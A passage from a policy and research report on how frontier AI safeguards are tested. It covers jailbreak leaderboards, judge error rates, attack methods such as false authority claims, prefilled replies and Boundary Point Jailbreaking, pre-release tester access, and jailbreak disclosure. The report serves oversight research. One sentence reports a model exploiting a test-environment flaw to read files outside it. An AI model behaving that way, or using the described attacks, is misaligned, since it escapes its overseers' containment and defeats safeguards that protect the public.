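The ceilings also apply only to static attacks built from these 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues expect adaptive methods to do better against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop improving. Boundary Point Jailbreaking had already beaten classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, Franco (2026) concludes that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to break than Grok and Gemini, but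 can still be broken.

### Mistakes by the judge

All of these results depend on GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts. To check them, five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand. The model's verdicts matched the final labels 89% of the time. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks (33% in biology).

Errors of this size can make a jailbreak that meets the 75% pass mark appear to miss it. Suppose a jailbreak works on 75% of requests, and the judge misses 23.6% of the successes at random. The measured success rate would be about 57%, and the jailbreak would almost certainly fail the last stage. To average a measured 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of requests.

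The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because 385 of the 500 expert-built variants passed on Grok 4.5. The judge must detect some jailbreaks much more reliably than others. Even so, the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low, and the absence of biology jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini may be partly due to the judge's misses as well as to the filters.

The true miss rate may also be above 23.6%. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, the hand-labelled sample contained about as many replies the judge had flagged as replies it had passed. If the judge passed most replies in the full test, as seems likely for the random variants, a larger share of replies there could be missed jailbreaks than in the sample.

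The judge's miss rate on the strongest models is unknown. The sample included 100 random replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The labellers first marked five of the GPT-5.5 replies as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed, but a second, blind review reversed those labels. That left no jailbreaks from either model in the sample, so it can't be used to estimate the judge's miss rate on them. The sample contained no replies from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

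The judge did not check whether answers were correct, so a jailbreak that produced wrong instructions still counted as a success. This could make a model's defences look weaker than they are. Gleave cites one study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and newer work from Anthropic in which recent frontier models lost almost no accuracy. Wrong answers therefore probably explain little of the difference between 385 universal jailbreaks and none.

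### What simple prompts were enough to find

Random search found far fewer jailbreaks than the expert, but it found the same weak points. Timm and colleagues compared the two methods' success rates across the five domains on Grok and Gemini, and the rank correlation over these ten combinations was 0.93. A company using only random search would have learned which domains to fix first. But both methods used the same 67 techniques, so their agreement doesn't show whether a different kind of attack would have found other weaknesses.

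An earlier FAR.AI test needed no search at all. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that they reached through DeepSeek's official interface. It refused every harmful request that they asked plainly. They then tried three jailbreaks:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
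|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model | The prompt | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | The prompt and system message | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled safety assessment | The prompt, system message and start of the reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

(A system message contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's prompt.)

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media for use on DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. It needed the least access and time of the attacks and did at least as well as the others. Because this one old prompt worked on every request, neither a better fuzzer nor white-box access could have added much to the conclusion that the defences failed, though white-box access might still help the company understand and fix the failure.

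The test also shows how misleading plain requests can be. A tester who sent nothing else would have given DeepSeek-V4-Pro a perfect score.

### Other ways to score deployed models

FAR.AI scored models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get the best score. Fable 5 is cautious enough for this to matter. Gleave says it treated a question about how sake ferments as a biology risk and passed it to a weaker model.

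Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The index uses four public test sets and a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves more sophisticated attacks to later versions.

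Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. This is reasonable, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. However, comparing a closed model with an open one is then partly comparing a full system with a model alone. The index doesn't show how well an open-weight model would do behind a company's filters.

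Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a different quantity, the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. Its attacks come from public contests and include conversations of several turns. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Its reports from November 2026 cover models newer than FAR.AI's:

| Model | Chemical misuse, breaks per attempt | Biological misuse, breaks per attempt |
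|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker who broke Astra's chemical safeguards in 1.4% of attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success in 50 tries, if the attempts were independent. One success wouldn't be a universal jailbreak, so a model can have a break rate above zero on Gray Swan's tracker and no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

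The break rate also depends on the attacker. In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model at least once.

UK AISI measures difficulty in time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave rough figures for how long the institute's own experts took to find a universal jailbreak:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
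|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older) | Over 7 hours (newer) |
| Kinds of harm on one model | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Davies's team had broken every model it tested. The times it took are a more realistic guide to what a skilled attacker could do than FAR.AI's dollar figures, because the experts could adapt. They are also harder to compare, because the experts learned from one test to the next. The team broke the older model in 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, so that time partly reflects the team's prior knowledge. The times also predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

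Davies attributes the improvement more to investment in safeguards than to smarter models. In data from a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a capability test explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Biological misuse took longer to jailbreak in Davies's tests, and robustness varied by domain on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Both findings fit Davies's explanation, since a model that resisted jailbreaks through general intelligence alone should resist them in every domain.

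The outside tests all show that robustness varies greatly between companies and domains. A leaderboard run by the security company F5 supports part of FAR.AI's ranking. In *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), F5 reported that Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But the order can change with the kind of attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the two tests ranked the models differently. FAR.AI's attacks included at most a scripted follow-up, so its ranking may not hold for longer conversations.

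FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as companies release new models. The July results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, for example. Before launching the leaderboard, FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report so that they could fix the weaknesses. A better score in a later round could mean that a company had improved its safeguards generally, or only that it had blocked the techniques in the report.

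### How testing conditions bias the results

A model can change while its name stays the same. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it days later, after the US government restricted access because of a cyber jailbreak. Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak by the time the model returned on 1 July. Franco's study appeared on 16 June and FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so their different conclusions may partly reflect a change in the safeguards. Anthropic announced the model's return, but a company can also adjust a classifier's threshold without telling anyone, and an outside tester might never notice.

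FAR.AI sent its prompts through programming interfaces, which often let customers write the system message. Users of a chatbot app usually can't, so two of the three DeepSeek attacks might not have been available to them. An app may also have its own filters, instructions and account checks.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. All four chatbots refused at first but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. These results are consistent with the zeros for Claude and GPT on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because getting help in one scenario is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. The tests don't show whether apps are weaker than programming interfaces, because that would require trying the same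 attacks on both.

Account bans can stop a tester early and make a system look stronger. How much bans hinder real attackers depends on how easily they can get new accounts. Gleave considers bans a weak defence for now, because resellers offer access even in China, where Anthropic doesn't allow accounts. An exemption from bans, like the one UK AISI's researchers had while developing Boundary Point Jailbreaking, can make a system look weaker than it is against ordinary customers.

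In the table below, "up" marks conditions that make safeguards look stronger than they would be against a skilled attacker with plenty of time and accounts. "Down" marks conditions that make safeguards look weaker than they are against the attackers named or, for judge errors, in general.

| Condition | Effect on measured robustness | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on queries | Up | Measured in the laboratory: Best-of-N unlocked 43.5% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B within 5 queries and 96% within 100 |
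| No adaptive attacks | Up | Measured in the laboratory: attacks on Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with a fixed attack to 96% with a search |
| Bans on testers' accounts | Up, if attackers can replace their accounts | Inferred |
| Exemption from bans | Down, for attackers who can't replace their accounts | Inferred |
| Judge misses real jailbreaks | Up | Error rate measured at 23.6%, mostly on weaker models; effect on the number of universal jailbreaks inferred |
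| Judge counts failed attacks as jailbreaks | Down | Error rate measured at 2.3%; effect on the number of universal jailbreaks inferred |
| Hidden change to the model or safeguards | Up or down, depending on the change | Inferred |
| Test of the programming interface, applied to the consumer app | Up if the app has weaker safeguards, down if it has stronger ones | Inferred |

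## The access evaluators get, and the argument over giving them more

Developers decide what outside testers can see. The main public record of those decisions is the system card, the technical report that a developer releases with a new model.

### Who tested Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes how eight groups attacked largely the same cyber safeguards. The two products have the same weights. Fable 5 is available to the public and has classifiers that block cyberattack work, while vetted partners get Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

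Most of the groups worked on tasks Anthropic had written, such as developing ransomware or exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic chose tasks its earlier models could usually complete, so a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

| Tester | System attacked | Access and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5, final safeguards | Free choice of methods; a few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions; sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable long task |
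| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, final safeguards | Free choice of methods; tried 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | Online arena, no programming interface; 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Same arena; about 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Custom attack software; five days adapting one attack, about five more on Boundary Point Jailbreaking | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
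| 10a Labs | Not stated, probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed |
| Anthropic's own attacking agent | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns; could rewind after a block | 5% of short tasks completed |

UK AISI and the unnamed partner attacked the same version of the safeguards and got opposite results on single questions. The safeguards scored perfectly against the partner, which used 30 jailbreaks that were already public. A developer who had hired only the partner could have published that score. UK AISI's red-teamers combined manual and automated methods, with help from cybersecurity experts, and had a working jailbreak within hours. Anthropic describes no difference in what the two groups could see, so the gap probably comes from skill and method, or from the questions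 they asked.

Participants in the bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find, could write the system message and add tools, including other AI models. But they couldn't send prompts through a programming interface or go back to the point before a block, which made heavily automated attacks impractical. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took 660,000 queries to beat an earlier Anthropic classifier, more than six times the number of attempts in the whole public bounty.

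The lack of successes in the private bounty is very weak evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break than the Opus 4.8 version. In the public contest, about one attempt in 50,000 succeeded. If the two were equally easy to break, and a submission in one contest was like an attempt in the other, 2,000 submissions would have produced no success about 96% of the time.

A bounty entry also had to complete a whole task, whereas UK AISI reported a jailbreak once the model answered single questions. UK AISI warned that it had little time and was adapting its methods to long tasks, so the hours it needed did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models.

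Anthropic's own agent had the same access to each model, so its results allow a fairer comparison between models. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. But these results can't show how much access matters. To measure that, one team would have to attack the same system with and without some extra information, and none of the eight groups did. McKenzie and colleagues came closer in the laboratory by varying whether the attacker knew which layer had blocked a prompt, but their attacks also differed in other ways.

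### Deeper access on record

Anthropic's account of these tests does not mention any outsider receiving classifier scores, activations or weights. Other documents describe a few kinds of deeper access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that outside evaluators tested versions of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI a set of malicious cyber queries, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

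| Kind of access | Who had it | System |
|---|---|---|
| Model with cyber safeguards lifted | UK AISI, for tests of ability | Early versions of Mythos 5 |
| Model without harmlessness training | Some outside evaluators | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Developer's own harmful queries | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 |
| Which stage blocked a prompt | Private firms | GPT-6 Astra |
| Model's reasoning and safeguard policies | OpenAI's own red-teamers | GPT-6 Astra |
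| Exemption from account bans | UK AISI's researchers | Systems attacked with Boundary Point Jailbreaking |

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. Using the developer's queries shows clearly that the answers broke the developer's rules, but it also limits the test to harms the developer had thought of.

Testers have also reached different results on GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tried 1,500 static attack variants and found no universal jailbreak. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. They don't describe the access or effort it required, so the two results show only that FAR.AI's search missed a universal jailbreak.

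Some testing happens independently of launches. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI calls the work an ongoing collaboration. A standing arrangement gives testers time to learn how a system works and to attack it again after a fix. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds on new models, as it did for Astra. These reruns check whether old weaknesses have returned but do little to find new ones.

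### The jailbreak report behind the June order

The US government's order of 12 June 2026, which took Fable 5 off the market, also covered Mythos 5. It required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). UK AISI was one suspected source of the concern. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that on launch day the institute's Xander Davies had announced progress towards a universal jailbreak. But it also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that a finding from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department.

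Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. By Anthropic's account, then, the order did result from an outside jailbreak test, and the technique needed only prompts.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model, and that applying that standard would stop nearly all new releases. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It showed the report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), she judged that the prompts had worked because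 they were defensive requests, the kind people make when fixing bugs.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tried the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. When the department lifted the controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" (the risks of a product reaching the wrong hands) in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

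By September, Anthropic had changed its rules to let every user of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, so part of what Amazon's researchers had achieved no longer counts as a bypass. A jailbreak count therefore means little unless readers know the policy in force during testing.

### Who may test before release

UK AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*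 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 out of pre-release testing by UK AISI, although it had let the institute test Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* found no clear reason for the difference. The June system card's chapter on the robustness of the cyber safeguards has a section on UK AISI's tests, but the same chapter in the September card does not.

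The White House request lasted less than three weeks. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes, though the report describes no duty to do so.

The US government's early access is voluntary too. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies may give agencies their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Ten days later, however, the government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market.

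A 30-day window sets when testers can see a model but not what their access includes, so an agency could spend the whole month sending prompts to a finished product. After the June order, Anthropic went further and promised designated agencies early access to the safeguards as well as the models, staff to work beside the evaluators, and the chance to test new safeguards built in response to jailbreaks. These commitments don't specify whether the agencies will receive classifier scores or internal policies.

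Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. Under the same framework, it gives outside evaluators versions of its models without harmlessness training. These versions let evaluators test what a model could do if its safeguards failed. To test how easily the safeguards fail, evaluators need them switched on.

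### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues consider black-box audits too weak for rigorous oversight. They point out that auditors must guess which inputs matter, and that these guesses shape the result. A developer who knows the test can also train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues also argue that a model that resists white-box attacks deserves more confidence than one that has resisted only prompts.

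The later experiments on Heads of Security and on unlearning support that view. But gradient attacks have done worse than text-only attacks on several models, so white-box access gives more assurance only if the auditor uses it well.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. They stress its fidelity, since when an auditor's query gets a harmful reply, nobody can doubt that the system produced it. Evidence from code or training data is less conclusive because a flaw there may never affect what the system does.

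They also argue that queries are practical because they do not expose proprietary algorithms or data. Queries take fewer resources than other methods, so auditors can repeat them often. The same test works on systems built in different ways, even after a developer changes its whole training process. Auditors can also run queries before release and try situations that have not yet arisen.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that auditors can't learn from queries what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they would add grey-box information, such as token probabilities, when an audit needs it. They doubt that full access is often necessary, because an audit that must work on many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny. The papers disagree mainly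 over how much evidence an auditor should need before asking to look inside a system.

For jailbreaks, the argument from fidelity is strongest against tampering tests, because they can cause failures that no customer of a hosted model could cause. It is weaker for layered systems, because a reply can accurately reflect how the whole system behaves without showing which layer produced it.

Fidelity also requires testers to query the system that users will have. Much of the outside testing of Fable 5's cyber safeguards used Opus 4.8 with a probe trained for that model. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems were similar but not identical. Cen and Alur's minimum would rule out relying on such a substitute.

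Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much more access the auditor needs. The regulator chooses a claim to presume true, as a court presumes innocence, and the other side has to disprove it.

Suppose a regulator requires that fewer than one in 1,000 prompts from an agreed source get past the safeguards. If the regulator presumes that the safeguards meet this standard, critics must find enough jailbreaks to show that they don't, and the presumption remains if a test finds none. If the regulator presumes that the safeguards don't meet it, the developer must show that they do, which would take about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, by the rule of three.

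If the standard allows a one-in-a-million chance that a particular prompt draws out a particular harmful answer, an auditor who sees only replies would need about three million tries with that prompt to prove that a model meets it. Token probabilities could give the chance in a single pass, so the auditor has a specific reason to ask for grey-box access. Neither test covers an attacker who searches for prompts outside the agreed set.

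### Leaks, trade secrets and secure access

Developers worry that deeper access will expose their weights or trade secrets. Stolen weights would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Cen and Alur count intellectual property, security and privacy among the interests an audit must balance. Some laws already protect trade secrets during assessments. California's privacy act, for example, requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but does not make them divulge trade secrets.

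Companies have also questioned whether deeper access is useful. Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

Three proposed measures could reduce the risk of leaks. A research interface can give auditors de facto white-box access. A secure room can give them fuller access while the weights stay on site. Legal duties of confidentiality can bind auditors, as they do in other industries. The measures can be combined, but each has drawbacks. An interface supports only the analyses it was built for, and a secure room limits who can take part and for how long.

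Safeguard signals should be easier to share than weights, because nobody can rebuild a model from a list of blocked prompts and a developer can switch the signals off when the test ends. The signals would still help an attacker who obtained them, so testers would need to keep them confidential.

Testing powerful agents also carries a risk that secrecy does not address. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after security controls failed in another incident. A group that receives a model with fewer safeguards needs strong containment of its own, and not every qualified tester has it.

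### Testers without an invitation

Independent researchers face a more basic problem, because asking a model for harmful help breaks most developers' rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that legal protection for security research may not cover them, since many disclosure programmes leave jailbreaks out. In August 2026 they found these routes for reporting a jailbreak:

| Developer | Route |
|---|---|
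| Anthropic | Bounty with a non-disclosure agreement for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; open, unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Bounty with a non-disclosure agreement for the same weapons |
| Google DeepMind | No disclosure programme for jailbreaks; feedback and legal forms inside the product |
| SpaceXAI | Outside the scope of its bounty; an email address |
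| Meta | Outside the scope of its disclosure programme |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Google has defended its approach by saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

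The non-disclosure agreements have a sound purpose, since publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help someone do serious harm. But Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. These rules probably make safeguards look stronger to the public than they are, because a developer can publish a long test in which no jailbreak succeeded and keep successful jailbreaks from another test private.

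Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers before release. But their complaint also applies to testers who have contacts inside the companies. FAR.AI has such contacts, yet it finds that developers dispute the severity of the flaws it reports and set their own timetables for fixing them.

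### Reporting access and severity

Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state their access and methods, since readers can't interpret a result without them. Anthropic does much of this in its June card. It names the stand-in model, discloses that bounty participants couldn't use an API or rewind, and gives rough figures for attempts and hours. But it doesn't state whether UK AISI could see which layer had blocked a prompt or had accounts that were exempt from bans, either of which could have made the attack easier.

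*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes more uniform reporting. Developers would publish results on shared benchmarks, how often their safeguards block harmless prompts, how easily testers got past the safeguards, and how well the model performed once they had. They would report separately for each major deployment, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A single score could not describe both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example.

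Jailbreak severity also needs a common scale. Soon after Fable 5's launch, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. The two sides had no agreed definition to settle the dispute. Anthropic created its four scales for cyber jailbreaks in response to such disputes. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system, modelled on the scores security researchers give software vulnerabilities.

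A scale can also make results harder to compare if developers change what they report. In June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak could be universal without being critical, for instance if it gave attackers little they couldn't get from weaker models, so the September statement doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

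Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't want developers alone to judge jailbreak reports. They propose published grading rules, appeals to an independent expert, and non-disclosure agreements that let researchers warn governments and other affected companies immediately and describe their work in general terms after a fix. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to receive and grade reports, coordinate fixes, and publish how many jailbreaks it receives and how long each developer takes to fix them.

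The CERT Coordination Center has taken reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinated fixes among the affected companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, though developers can still choose whether to respond.
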